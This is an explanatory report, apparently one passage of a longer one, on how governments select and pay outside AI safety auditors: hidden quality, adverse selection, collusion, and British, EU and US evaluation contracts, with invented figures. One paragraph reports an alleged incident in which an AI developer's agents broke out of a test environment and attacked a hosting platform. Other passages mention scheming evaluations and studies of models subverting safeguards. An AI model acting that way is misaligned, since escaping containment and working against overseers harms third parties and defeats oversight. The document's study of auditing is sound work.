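# How Public Bodies Choose Third-Party AI Safety Auditors: Tenders, Hidden Quality and Collusion

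## What a public body buys when it buys an AI safety audit

An AI safety audit is an outside examination of an AI model, or of its developer's safety practices, that ends in a reported judgement. The auditor may be a firm, a non-profit or an institute, and the audited company is the developer or operator whose system or practices the auditor examines. Governments want these audits because outsiders mostly cannot check developers' safety claims. Some governments now hire auditors themselves, or decide which ones may do the work. A public buyer is a government body that selects and pays an auditor. Like buyers of other kinds of audit, it can read the report but can rarely tell how good the work behind it was.

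### What the auditor does

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts AI audits by what the auditor examines. A governance audit reviews the company's documents on how it manages risk, including its danger thresholds, emergency protocols and division of responsibilities. A security audit checks whether an outsider could steal the model or the company's data. A model audit tests the AI system and requires most of the rare skill. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a machine can score, are at the cheap end. Adversarial testing costs more because people have to try to make the model do something its developer does not want, such as help with a cyberattack. Testers call this work "black-box" when they see only what goes into the model and what comes out, "white-box" when they can inspect its inner workings, and "gray-box" when they have something in between.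 There are also studies of what happens when many people use the system.

An evaluation is a technical test of what a model can do or tends to do. An audit often includes several evaluations and a judgement of what they show together. Stein and colleagues split the work into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. A public body can buy one of these steps and do another itself.

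AI safety audits vary greatly in depth. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "assurance levels" for audits of the most capable models. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything important. They place the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest level and think the top two are not yet feasible. Several of them work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations whose business is testing models, so they have an interest in demand for deeper audits. But placing current practice at the lowest level is also an awkward admission about what their own organisations supply. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that an audit's conclusions can become outdated within days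 or weeks, because the model, the software around it and its users' habits keep changing.

### Why a clean report is hard to read

If an auditor reports no serious fault, the model may be safe or the auditor may have searched badly, and the report can look the same either way. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. Car repair is the standard example.

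An example with invented figures shows how much a clean report can leave unknown. A public buyer wants an audit of one model, which has a serious fault with probability 0.2. Finding the fault is worth €12m to the buyer. A thorough auditor costs €0.9m and finds the fault, if it exists, 80% of the time. A cursory auditor costs €0.4m and finds it 30% of the time. Half of all candidates are thorough, but the buyer cannot tell which ones. For simplicity, neither type reports a fault that is not there.

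| Illustration (invented figures) | Thorough auditor | Cursory auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the audit | €0.9m | €0.4m |
| Chance of finding a fault that exists | 80% | 30% |
| Expected value of the search | €1.92m | €0.72m |
| Net value to the buyer | €1.02m | €0.32m |
| Chance of a clean report | 84% | 94% |
| Chance of a hidden fault after a clean report | 4.8% | 14.9% |

The expected value of the thorough search is 0.2 × 0.8 × €12m, or €1.92m, and subtracting the cost leaves €1.02m. The same sum for the cursory auditor leaves €0.32m. A buyer who picks blindly and pays cost gets the average, €0.67m, so not knowing whom it is hiring costs it €0.35m an audit compared with hiring a thorough auditor every time. (Thoroughness does not always pay. The extra €0.5m buys 50 percentage points of detection, which is worth the money only if the chance of a fault is above one in twelve.)

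The buyer learns very little from the report itself about whether the auditor is thorough. Before the report arrives, the chance that the auditor is thorough is 50%. After a clean report, it is 47%. If the same auditor delivers clean reports on ten unrelated models with the same odds of a fault, the chance falls to about 25%. That is reason for suspicion but weak grounds for dismissing the auditor, and by then the buyer has paid for ten audits.

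A real buyer is worse off than this one, because it does not know the figures in the table either. One reason is that testing methods are unsettled. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, doubts that results generalise much beyond the specific settings of the test. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that itself tests models, criticised evaluations of "scheming", which test whether a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. The institute found that many of these evaluations relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. Researchers who run such tests reply, fairly, that extreme cases show what a model can do, but a buyer still has no agreed standard of careful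 work.

Public buyers also will not quickly learn from incidents which auditors are careless. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. When California sued OpenAI that November, the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation, and an incident does not necessarily mean that an audit missed a fault. If it is true, though, serious incidents are more common inside the companies than they appear from outside, and a public buyer would have had little chance to learn which auditors should have foreseen them.

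Confidentiality makes checking harder still. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redaction and did. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists but have to take METR's reading of it on trust, even though METR says much of it allowed more than one plausible interpretation.

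A second expert with enough access can, however, tell good work from bad. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on its own models and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. A public buyer usually has neither the expert nor the access, and getting them costs money.

### Four ways the purchase can go wrong

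*Adverse selection* is the tendency of a selection rule to attract or pick worse suppliers because the buyer cannot see their quality. In the illustration, a buyer that takes the lowest bid gets the cursory auditor, which can profitably bid €0.5m, while a thorough auditor loses money on any bid below €0.9m.

*Moral hazard* is the temptation for a hired firm to do less work than it promised, because its effort is hard to observe. An auditor might promise six weeks of adversarial testing for a fixed fee, do two, and hand in a clean report that nobody can distinguish from one based on the full six weeks. Even an auditor with excellent staff can do this, so picking a capable firm does not remove the problem.

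*Bid-rigging* is an agreement among bidders on who will win a tender or what each will bid. If only two firms can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, they might agree to alternate each year, with one bidding too high to win so that the other can charge more than it could if they competed.

*Auditor capture* is an open or tacit deal in which an auditor softens its findings in return for a benefit from the company it audits. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes the best-known case, in which Arthur Andersen ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron, which it audited while earning millions from it in consulting fees.

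### Who hires the auditor

How much a public body has to worry about each of these depends on who hires the auditor. Under *public hire*, the public body picks and pays the auditor. Under a *licensed list*, the company picks from auditors that a public body has approved. Under *free choice*, the company can hire any auditor.

Who chooses the auditor affects what it has to do to get its next job. In the idealised picture that Stein and colleagues draw from the auditing literature, auditors win repeat appointments by doing good work if a public body appoints them, and by being lenient if the company does. Public appointment also has drawbacks, since tendering is slow and rigid and access may depend on security clearances. Stein and colleagues also caution that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest anyway, for instance because they do consulting work on the side.

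Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose AI, evaluate a model when the developer's documents do not settle whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. Koivula and Tlaie note that the Code of Practice accompanying the Act also specifies situations that call for an independent assessment, but in those cases the developer brings in the assessor. A European model may in time go through both arrangements.

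The licensed list has supporters in the United States, but only parts of it exist so far. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, provides for "independent verification organizations". According to CNBC (2026), the policy non-profit Fathom proposed a version in which the government would license these bodies to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. California's governor signed two laws in September 2026, one on standards for such organisations and one creating a registry of evaluators. The same month he asked experts to recommend, by November, whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

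California seems to be building its list of auditors before requiring anyone to hire from it, while Illinois has created the duty first. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, requires the largest developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028 of whether they followed their own safety plans. Each company chooses its auditor almost freely, subject to a general demand for competence and a ban on shared financial interests. James and Chase Malackowski, writing in The Korea Times, call this the first time an American government has required an outside check on an AI company's safety claims. They also complain that the profession needed to do the checking does not exist yet. They founded a company that sells AI assurance and would profit from such a profession, but they appear to be right that the qualification rules are thin.

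The White House accord of 29 September 2026 lets AI companies choose their own auditors but does not require them to be audited. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document, which says each company should run internal controls, have an internal team check them, partner with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. All of this is voluntary, and the accord carries no penalties. The National Law Review points out that it also leaves open who counts as independent and whether anyone will publish the audits.

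Some of the signatories had already promised more. Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised outsiders "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), of 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work on those terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than the METR team.

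OpenAI followed on 16 November with four narrower engagements, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own safeguards (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

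Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that this falls well short of Altman's promise because the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to freely. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger Zvi's objection in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* is probably more important. He points out that none of the four engagements checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, a question an Illinois auditor will have to answer in 2028.

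No public body picks or pays anyone under the accord or the pledges. Both still matter to public buyers, because the laboratories are now signing up the organisations that those buyers would want to bid for their tenders.

### Who can do the work

Few people do this work. METR, a non-profit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center, had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. CNBC reported that it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff by October 2026. Its funding has grown much faster, from $13.6m in contributions in all of 2024 to commitments of around $71m over six months, announced in August 2026. Despite these sums, its chief executive says it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If that is typical, a public buyer that raises its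 fees will, in the short run, mostly bid up the pay of people already in the field.

METR takes no payment from companies for its assessments, though it accepts free access and tokens (computing credit for running the models). Few others can afford to work unpaid. Vals AI, a specialist firm, sells tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks. It grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40m funding round in August. SecureBio, a non-profit like METR, covers biological risk and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

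The accounting and consulting firms are far larger. Accenture works with Anthropic through Faculty, its specialist AI business, and Anthropic pays for that work directly. Large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against written rules, which is the kind of audit Illinois wants, but the Malackowskis doubt that these firms can easily fit knowledge of frontier models into their methods. They say the specialist evaluators have the technical depth but test models rather than certify compliance, and often have research ties to the companies they would have to examine. It is not clear that either group could do a whole audit alone at present. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia as a solution, but these would also leave fewer separate bidders for each contract.

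METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its team at Anthropic alone makes up more than a tenth of its staff. A public body that put an audit of either company's models out to tender might find that the most capable bidder is working inside that company, has worked there recently, or would like to be let back in.

### When public bodies audit for themselves

A public body can also do the audit with its own staff instead of buying one. To see when governments do this, Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all American. The regimes cover the airworthiness of civil aircraft, radio-frequency devices, medical software, company accounts, risk monitoring of securities, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. For each regime, Stein and colleagues asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence,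 who judges it and who checks the auditors.

Public bodies did more of the work where the audit was "critical", meaning that the possible harm to third parties is large, the risks are poorly understood, checking the company's claims is expensive and the information involved is sensitive. They also did more in concentrated markets, since a government office can deal with a few large companies itself. In aviation, the public body is heavily involved in every step. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence and the public body judges only the auditors, because there are too many devices for it to assess and a faulty one does limited damage.

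They conclude from this that a government should first ask how critical an AI audit is, because a critical one needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. The government should then ask who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, and choose the auditor accordingly. For the most capable models, they want public bodies directly involved in white-box and gray-box tests for grave dangers such as threats to national security, while governance audits, most security audits and simple benchmarks could go to a private market under public supervision.

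The evidence is fairly weak. Nine cases can show a pattern but not what causes it, and the researchers say they did not measure whether any of the regimes worked. They also rely on rough proxies, using the length of international standards and the share still in draft to gauge how uncertain a risk is, and government secrecy grades to gauge how sensitive the information is. They describe how governments tend to divide the work and assume that the division roughly suits the conditions. Their advice on white-box testing does not depend much on the statistics, though. If a test reveals a working method for a cyberattack, there is a clear case for limiting how many outside firms see it.

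Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of full-time staff to do the auditing in-house, and that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. At that rate, METR's entire staff could cover about four threats at once. They scaled the estimate to an American generative AI industry worth $25bn in 2024 and call it a simplistic first attempt, so the exact number deserves little weight. For surges of work, they suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited outside experts and use framework agreements, which fix contract terms in advance so that the buyer can call experts in quickly.

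## How governments have bought AI evaluations so far

Governments have so far bought parts of AI safety audits more often than whole ones. They mostly pay outsiders to build tests, recruit people for experiments or study a particular risk, and leave their own staff to judge each model. The contracts published by the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States are useful to anyone planning to buy an audit, because many of the same organisations would probably bid for it.

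### Building a test and judging a company

A buyer can check a test much more easily than an auditor's verdict on a model. The UK's AI Security Institute buys outside help through its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In one contract, DSIT ordered designs for a "cyber range", a mock computer network on which a model attempts attacks. The supplier had to provide a working solution to every task to prove that it could be solved, a program to mark the model's attempts, and an estimate of the expertise a human would need. Institute staff can run the solutions and the marking program to check that they work. The supplier was not allowed to try the tasks on any model that keeps logs, presumably because the model's developer might then see the tasks.

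The institute also keeps in regular contact with its suppliers while they work. The supplier's team meets an institute researcher once a week under the contract in DSIT's *AI Specific Attacks and Safeguards* (2024), which pays for research into new attacks on models and defences against them. A supplier that skipped most of its work under such a contract would soon have little to show at these meetings.

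None of the contracts described here requires a supplier to judge a named company. The EU's contractors come closest, since they may have to run complex evaluations on demand. The work in DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* also involves examining models, through adversarial testing (red-teaming). DSIT did buy one outside review of its own institute's methods for assessing risk, from SaferAI, a Paris organisation that works on AI risk (DSIT, 2025).

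These contracts are therefore decent evidence of who is willing to bid, but weak evidence of how well a government can pick an auditor whose work it cannot check.

### Open tenders

Anyone who meets the published conditions may bid in an open tender. The buyer advertises the contract, sets a deadline and ranks the bids by criteria it fixed in advance. It can also divide the contract into lots, so a small specialist can bid for the part it understands.

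The EU's AI Office chose this route for a tender worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, has six lots. Five cover one kind of risk each:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI
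- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, such as damage to democratic processes

The sixth pays for software, cloud computing and methods for testing "agentic" models, which carry out tasks over many steps on their own.

The five risk lots involve much the same work, though its scope varies. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm could come about and set thresholds. It builds new tests that stay private to the Commission, adapts existing public ones, and writes a standard procedure and reporting template for assessing risk. It also briefs the AI Office on new models and incidents. When asked, it runs complex evaluations such as red-teaming or "uplift studies", experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. A contractor may therefore help to set a threshold and later test whether a model has crossed it.

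Winners have announced the contractors for two of the lots. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and its subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI expects to provide threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. It is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on the manipulation lot.

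Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is doing the sociotechnical work with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis previously helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

Both groups have about three years. If the six lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.5m, or €0.5m a year, and six organisations share the CBRN lot's money. These sums are small compared with METR's recent funding, so money alone is unlikely to draw the best evaluators to the EU tender.

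The Commission's notice contains no weights for quality and price and no rules on conflicts of interest. Bidders had to look for such terms in the separate specifications.

DSIT used an open tender for chemistry and biology tests, which it advertised in *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), and gave bidders a month. Anyone could download the full documents, including the award criteria, for free from a procurement website. Three suppliers bid, and Deloitte won a contract worth £950,000. Under the contract, described in DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), Deloitte writes questions and marking schemes, supplies experts to grade answers, and has experts attempt the questions so that the institute can compare a model with people. Deloitte was likely to subcontract the 9% of the work that needs a laboratory.

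### Pre-approved supplier lists

DSIT has placed at least half of its known contracts for the institute through lists of pre-approved suppliers. The usual kind is a dynamic purchasing system, an electronic list that suppliers can apply to join at any time. When a department has a job, it invites suppliers on the list to bid, and the resulting contract is called a "call-off". The department does not have to advertise the job to anyone else, as DSIT noted in *Human Uplift Studies* (2024), so a firm that is not on the list may not hear of the contract until another firm has won it.

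Some call-offs are real competitions. DSIT received 18 tenders for its *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* contract (2025), 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. Quality counted for 70% of the marks, price for 20%, and "social value", the British government's term for wider public benefits, for 10%. Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, won. DSIT initially estimated the contract's value at £2.5m but signed for £5m, and did not explain the doubling in the notice. More firms might have bid if the estimate had been £5m.

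Other call-offs may have involved no competition. Contracts Finder, one of the British government's websites for contract notices, uses the same category for a small competition among listed suppliers and a direct purchase from one of them. One notice in this category, DSIT (2026), records a £348,959 contract for RAND Europe, a research institute, to develop ways of monitoring the risks of AI in critical national infrastructure. The notice doesn't give the number of bids, so it is unclear whether RAND Europe had any competitors.

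The main attraction of a call-off is speed. DSIT's open tender took six months from advertisement to contract, and the EU tender took about as long. Werner (2025), in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, reported that the EU tender launched in mid-July 2025, with bids due on 25 August, and Technopolis held its first project meeting the following January. By contrast, DSIT awarded the RAND Europe call-off contract 14 days after bids closed. Call-offs can take longer, though. Pattern Labs, a cybersecurity firm, waited three and a half months after the bid deadline for the call-off contract in DSIT (2024), a period that included a general election.

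According to DSIT (2025), Smarter Society received £2.3m under one call-off to administer a fund for outside evaluations. The institute wanted to "massively increase" the number of tests it could run, and a fund can pay many small suppliers without a separate government tender for each. According to another DSIT notice (2025), the institute also gives grants to outside researchers through its Challenge Fund. These grants do not go through any of the tender procedures.

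### A shared agreement with several suppliers

The American example is smaller. In August 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose five suppliers to write tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, according to its announcement, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). They are Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. NIST posted the opportunity on the federal government's contracts website, then picked the five under simplified rules for smaller purchases.

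Each supplier has a "basic ordering agreement", which sets the terms for future orders but does not promise any, so a supplier could spend time and money getting onto the list and never receive an order. NIST can spend at most $3m in total under the agreements over a first year and up to four more, an average of $0.6m a year if it uses all five. NIST does not disclose in the notice how many firms applied or how it will divide the orders.

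Compared with the British lists, this arrangement gives the buyer a small group of suppliers it has already vetted. Each supplier can also tell who its likely rivals are, which makes collusion easier.

### Direct awards

In a direct award, the buyer picks a supplier without letting others bid. DSIT has used this procedure at least five times for the institute, and the public learned of each contract only afterwards. For four of them, DSIT gave the same legal reason, the absence of competition "for technical reasons". For example, DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) states that only Pattern Labs could supply the work. DSIT made the same claim about Turing Innovations for red-teaming and, in a notice (DSIT, 2024), about FutureHouse, a San Francisco research organisation, for biology tests.

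Later purchases cast some doubt on these claims, or at least show that they soon went out of date. In February 2024 DSIT said that only Pattern Labs could do its cyber evaluation work, but 17 months later it signed a cyber and autonomy contract for which 18 suppliers had bid. In January 2024 it said that only FutureHouse could supply the biology tests, but that September three suppliers bid for the chemistry and biology contract. The jobs were not identical, and new firms may have entered the market in between. The institute was also only a few months old when it made four of the five awards, and it was probably in a hurry. DSIT did not cite urgency, though it would have been an understandable reason for a direct award.

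Three of the five contracts also grew after DSIT had signed them. The Pattern Labs contract rose from £195,434 to £293,151, an increase of exactly 50%, according to an amended notice by DSIT (2024). DSIT published the red-teaming notice because a change to the contract had raised its value above the threshold for the main procurement website. DSIT also extended a contract for chemistry benchmarks, originally a direct award, to £148,897 (Contracts Finder, 2024). An urgent pilot can thus become a larger contract without any other supplier getting a chance to bid. The sums are small, but a buyer of audits could get used to extending larger contracts in the same way.

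### Experts appointed under the AI Act

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts, who can come from the scientific panel that the Act creates to advise the AI Office. Under Article 68, these experts must have expertise in AI, be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Act leaves the procedure for choosing them to a separate implementing act.

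The panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert that a model poses a risk, and such an alert is one of the grounds for an evaluation. The same group can therefore prompt an evaluation and supply the people who carry it out. This saves time, but an expert who has publicly expressed concern about a model may find it awkward to conclude that it is safe.

It is unclear whether a contractor from the €9.08m tender would count as an appointed expert. The Commission describes the contractors' job as technical assistance with its own enforcement, and the question has little relevance while they only build tests. If the AI Office asked one of them to carry out a whole evaluation on its behalf, the independence condition would probably apply. SecureBio would then have to explain its work on an Anthropic risk report.

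### Where suppliers compete

The table lists 14 contracts that DSIT signed for the institute between January 2024 and December 2025. The values include later increases that DSIT published. A dash means the notice does not give the number of bids.

| Date | Work | Supplier | Value | Procedure | Tenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024 | Biology tests | FutureHouse | £235,084 | Direct award | 1 |
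| Jan 2024 | Chemistry benchmarks | Signature Science | £148,897 | Direct award | – |
| Feb 2024 | Cyber evaluations and advice | Pattern Labs | £293,151 | Direct award | 1 |
| Mar 2024 | Red-teaming | Turing Innovations | £160,750 | Direct award | 1 |
| Aug 2024 | Biology uplift study in a laboratory | Imperial College Projects | £210,281 | Call-off | 2 |
| Sep 2024 | Design of cyber evaluations | Pattern Labs | £459,000 | Call-off | – |
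| Sep 2024 | Attacks on models and defences | Pattern Labs | £459,875 | Not stated | – |
| Oct 2024 | Running a fund for evaluations | Smarter Society | £2,300,000 | Call-off | – |
| Nov 2024 | Routine security testing | Arcanum | £150,000 | Call-off | 14 |
| Feb 2025 | Chemistry and biology tests | Deloitte | £950,000 | Open tender | 3 |
| Jul 2025 | Cyber and autonomy research | Rethink Priorities UK | £5,000,000 | Call-off | 18 |
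| Aug 2025 | Participants for experiments | Prolific | £5,000,000 | Call-off | 2 |
| Oct 2025 | Review of the institute's risk methods | SaferAI | £63,543 | Direct award | 1 |
| Dec 2025 | Risks to critical infrastructure | RAND Europe | £348,959 | Call-off | – |

The contracts total about £15.8m. Two £5m contracts make up nearly two-thirds of that, and the five direct awards only 6%. Most of the institute's spending therefore went to suppliers that faced at least one rival. It is less reassuring that the direct awards, which involved no competition, covered some of the most specialised work.

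Competition seems to depend mainly on what the job requires. Fourteen firms bid for DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* (2024), which covers ordinary computer security testing of up to 20 applications a year under an established standard called CHECK. Plenty of firms do this kind of work. The £5m cyber and autonomy contract is for broadly defined research and evaluations, so many kinds of organisation could plausibly apply.

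The contracts with two or three bidders required scarcer resources, and few organisations have a suitable laboratory or access to enough participants. Imperial College Projects had to run a randomised trial in which people with different levels of biology training attempted a laboratory task with the help of an internet search, an AI model or a human expert. Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, had to find between 400 and 25,000 participants for each study of AI's effects on people, and about 200 for each of roughly 20 uplift studies, according to DSIT (2025).

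Neither the size of the contract nor the openness of the procedure explains the number of bids. One of the £5m contracts drew 18 bids and the other drew two, while the only open tender drew three, far fewer than the two call-offs that drew the most. These comparisons rest on five contracts with more than one bid, so another dozen notices could easily change the pattern.

We can learn even less about competition from the direct awards, because a buyer that asks only one firm for an offer will receive only one, however many others could have done the work. The 18 bids for the cyber and autonomy contract may overstate the competition, because some may not have been good enough to win, and DSIT did not publish how many were.

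For a public body that wants a company audited, the chemistry and biology contracts are probably a better guide than the one with 18 bidders, because auditing a leading model also requires scarce skills.

### The same suppliers in several places

Three of NIST's five suppliers also have evaluation work from European governments, all of it in chemistry or biology. SecureBio is in the EU's CBRN group. Deloitte's American consulting business is on NIST's list, and its British firm has the £950,000 contract with DSIT. Signature Science, a contractor in Texas, supplied the chemistry benchmarks in DSIT's *Automated benchmarking and red line knowledge identification (Chem)* (2024).

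Other organisations appear more than once within Europe. SaferAI helps build the EU's CBRN tests and has reviewed the British institute's risk methods, and FAR.AI works on two of the EU's lots. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, received three of the 14 British contracts, worth £1.2m in total. Its chief executive has spoken as an invited expert at an AI Office meeting on assessing the systemic risks of general-purpose models.

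None of this is improper. The field is small, and a supplier that has already built good biology tests for one government is an obvious choice for another. SecureBio (2026) plans to fit existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's assessment framework, which should be cheaper than writing new ones.

But relying on the same supplier means that if SecureBio's tests miss a way that a model could help to make a pathogen, governments on both sides of the Atlantic may miss it too, and each may be reassured by the other's result. A re-check, meaning a second, independent examination of an auditor's work, would also be harder to arrange in biology, because a government would have to find a qualified organisation that had not helped to write the original tests. Overlapping consortia also give competitors regular reasons to talk to one another, which could make bid-rigging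 easier.

### Gaps in the record

The notices are not a reliable record of how DSIT chose its suppliers. Most give "Price" as the only award criterion, even for direct awards, where there was no other price to compare. DSIT stated when it advertised the chemistry and biology contract that price was not the only criterion, but it listed only price when it announced that Deloitte had won. For the review by SaferAI, it gave technical quality a weight of 100 and price another 100. Only one of the 14 contracts, for cyber and autonomy, has a believable set of weights, so nobody can work out from the notices how often DSIT chose a supplier because its price was lowest.

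Some contracts are also hard to find. DSIT published the £5m contract with Prolific under the title "5000000" and the FutureHouse contract under "235084", apparently because someone entered the contract value in the title field. It published Smarter Society's award almost a year after making it and six months after the contract ended. That notice does not name the evaluators who received money from the fund through Smarter Society, so the public record does not identify them.

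The table is incomplete for a similar reason. Stotles, a company that collects procurement notices, lists early DSIT contracts for biology benchmarks (£289,800) and for recruiting participants (£220,000) under a different department and doesn't name the suppliers. DSIT later ran another competition for biology benchmarks, described in its *AI Safety Institute: LLM Bio Benchmarking*. Some contracts are themselves public. PublicTechnology, a trade publication, quoted from the Pattern Labs agreement on attacks and defences, although DSIT had redacted parts of the published version.

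The most serious gap is in information about the quality of suppliers' work. A buyer normally publishes an award notice when it signs a contract, before the supplier has done the work, and no buyer followed any of these notices with a published score for what the supplier delivered. The institute's researchers must have opinions about which suppliers built tests that worked and which needed constant correction, but other governments cannot read them.

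Repeat contracts are the nearest substitute for direct evidence of a supplier's quality. DSIT hired Pattern Labs twice more after its first contract, which suggests that the institute was satisfied. But the firm may also have had an advantage over newcomers because it already knew the staff and their systems. A government thinking of hiring the same firm would learn more by calling the institute than by reading the procurement notices.

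## Why the lowest price can select the weakest auditor

Awarding a contract to the lowest bidder is the easiest choice to defend in public, because anyone can compare the prices. Rules meant to keep officials honest often require it. In Kellogg Insight's *How to Award Contracts When You Are Concerned about Quality*, the economist Nicola Persico warns that choosing on price attracts fly-by-night firms with little more than a post-office box. With AI safety audits, the main risk is adverse selection, in which the lowest bid comes from a weak auditor.

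### How a tender favours the cursory auditor

In the illustration from the first section, a thorough audit costs €0.9m and is worth €1.92m, a cursory one costs €0.4m and is worth €0.72m, and half of the candidate auditors are thorough. Because a cursory auditor can always underbid a thorough one, a thorough auditor wins only if every bidder is thorough. With n bidders, the probability of a thorough winner is therefore 0.5 to the power n, which is 25% with two and 3% with five.

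This example assumes that competition pushes the price down to the second-lowest cost among the bidders. If at least two bidders plan a cursory audit, the price falls to €0.4m and the buyer nets €0.32m. If only one does, it can win with a bid just under €0.9m, the cost of a thorough audit, and the buyer loses about €0.18m.

| Illustration (invented figures) | Chance that the winner is thorough | Buyer's expected net value |
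|---|---|---|
| Lowest price, 2 bidders | 25% | €0.25m |
| Lowest price, 3 bidders | 12.5% | €0.22m |
| Lowest price, 5 bidders | 3% | €0.26m |
| Lowest price, 10 bidders | 0.1% | €0.32m |
| Random draw at a fixed €0.9m | 50% | €0.42m |

A buyer that chose a candidate at random and paid it €0.9m would do better than with any of these tenders. It would pay €0.5m more than in a tender with several cursory bidders, but it would get a thorough audit half the time. If fewer than about 42% of the candidates were thorough, however, the buyer would overpay for a cursory audit so often that it would do better to accept one at €0.4m.

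The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970, using second-hand cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who withdraw. The average car on sale is now worse, so buyers offer even less, and in the extreme case only lemons remain.

The market in the illustration has not reached Akerlof's collapse, which would begin only if fewer than 15% of the candidates were thorough. A randomly chosen auditor does work worth €1.32m on average, which is more than enough to pay for a thorough one. Thorough auditors lose because the contract goes to the lowest bidder. But an auditor that keeps losing tenders eventually has to leave the market or cut corners, so repeated lowest-price tenders could push the share of thorough auditors down towards 15%.

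### When an auction is the wrong way to buy

In *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms* (1995), Manelli and Vincent worked out when a buyer should use an auction if only the sellers know the quality of what they sell. They found that auctions are often inefficient in this situation, and that the buyer often does best to put the suppliers in some order and make each a take-it-or-leave-it offer until one accepts. In the illustration, offering €0.9m to the first supplier on a shuffled list has the same result as the random draw. Manelli and Vincent put it more bluntly in their 1992 working paper, writing that auctions in such settings typically deliver the lowest quality and are the best method in only a small class of cases.

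Whether an auction is a good idea depends on how fast quality rises with cost. Write c for a supplier's cost and v(c) for what its work is worth to the buyer. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023), in *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, express the condition for a buyer that cares only about its own budget through one function:

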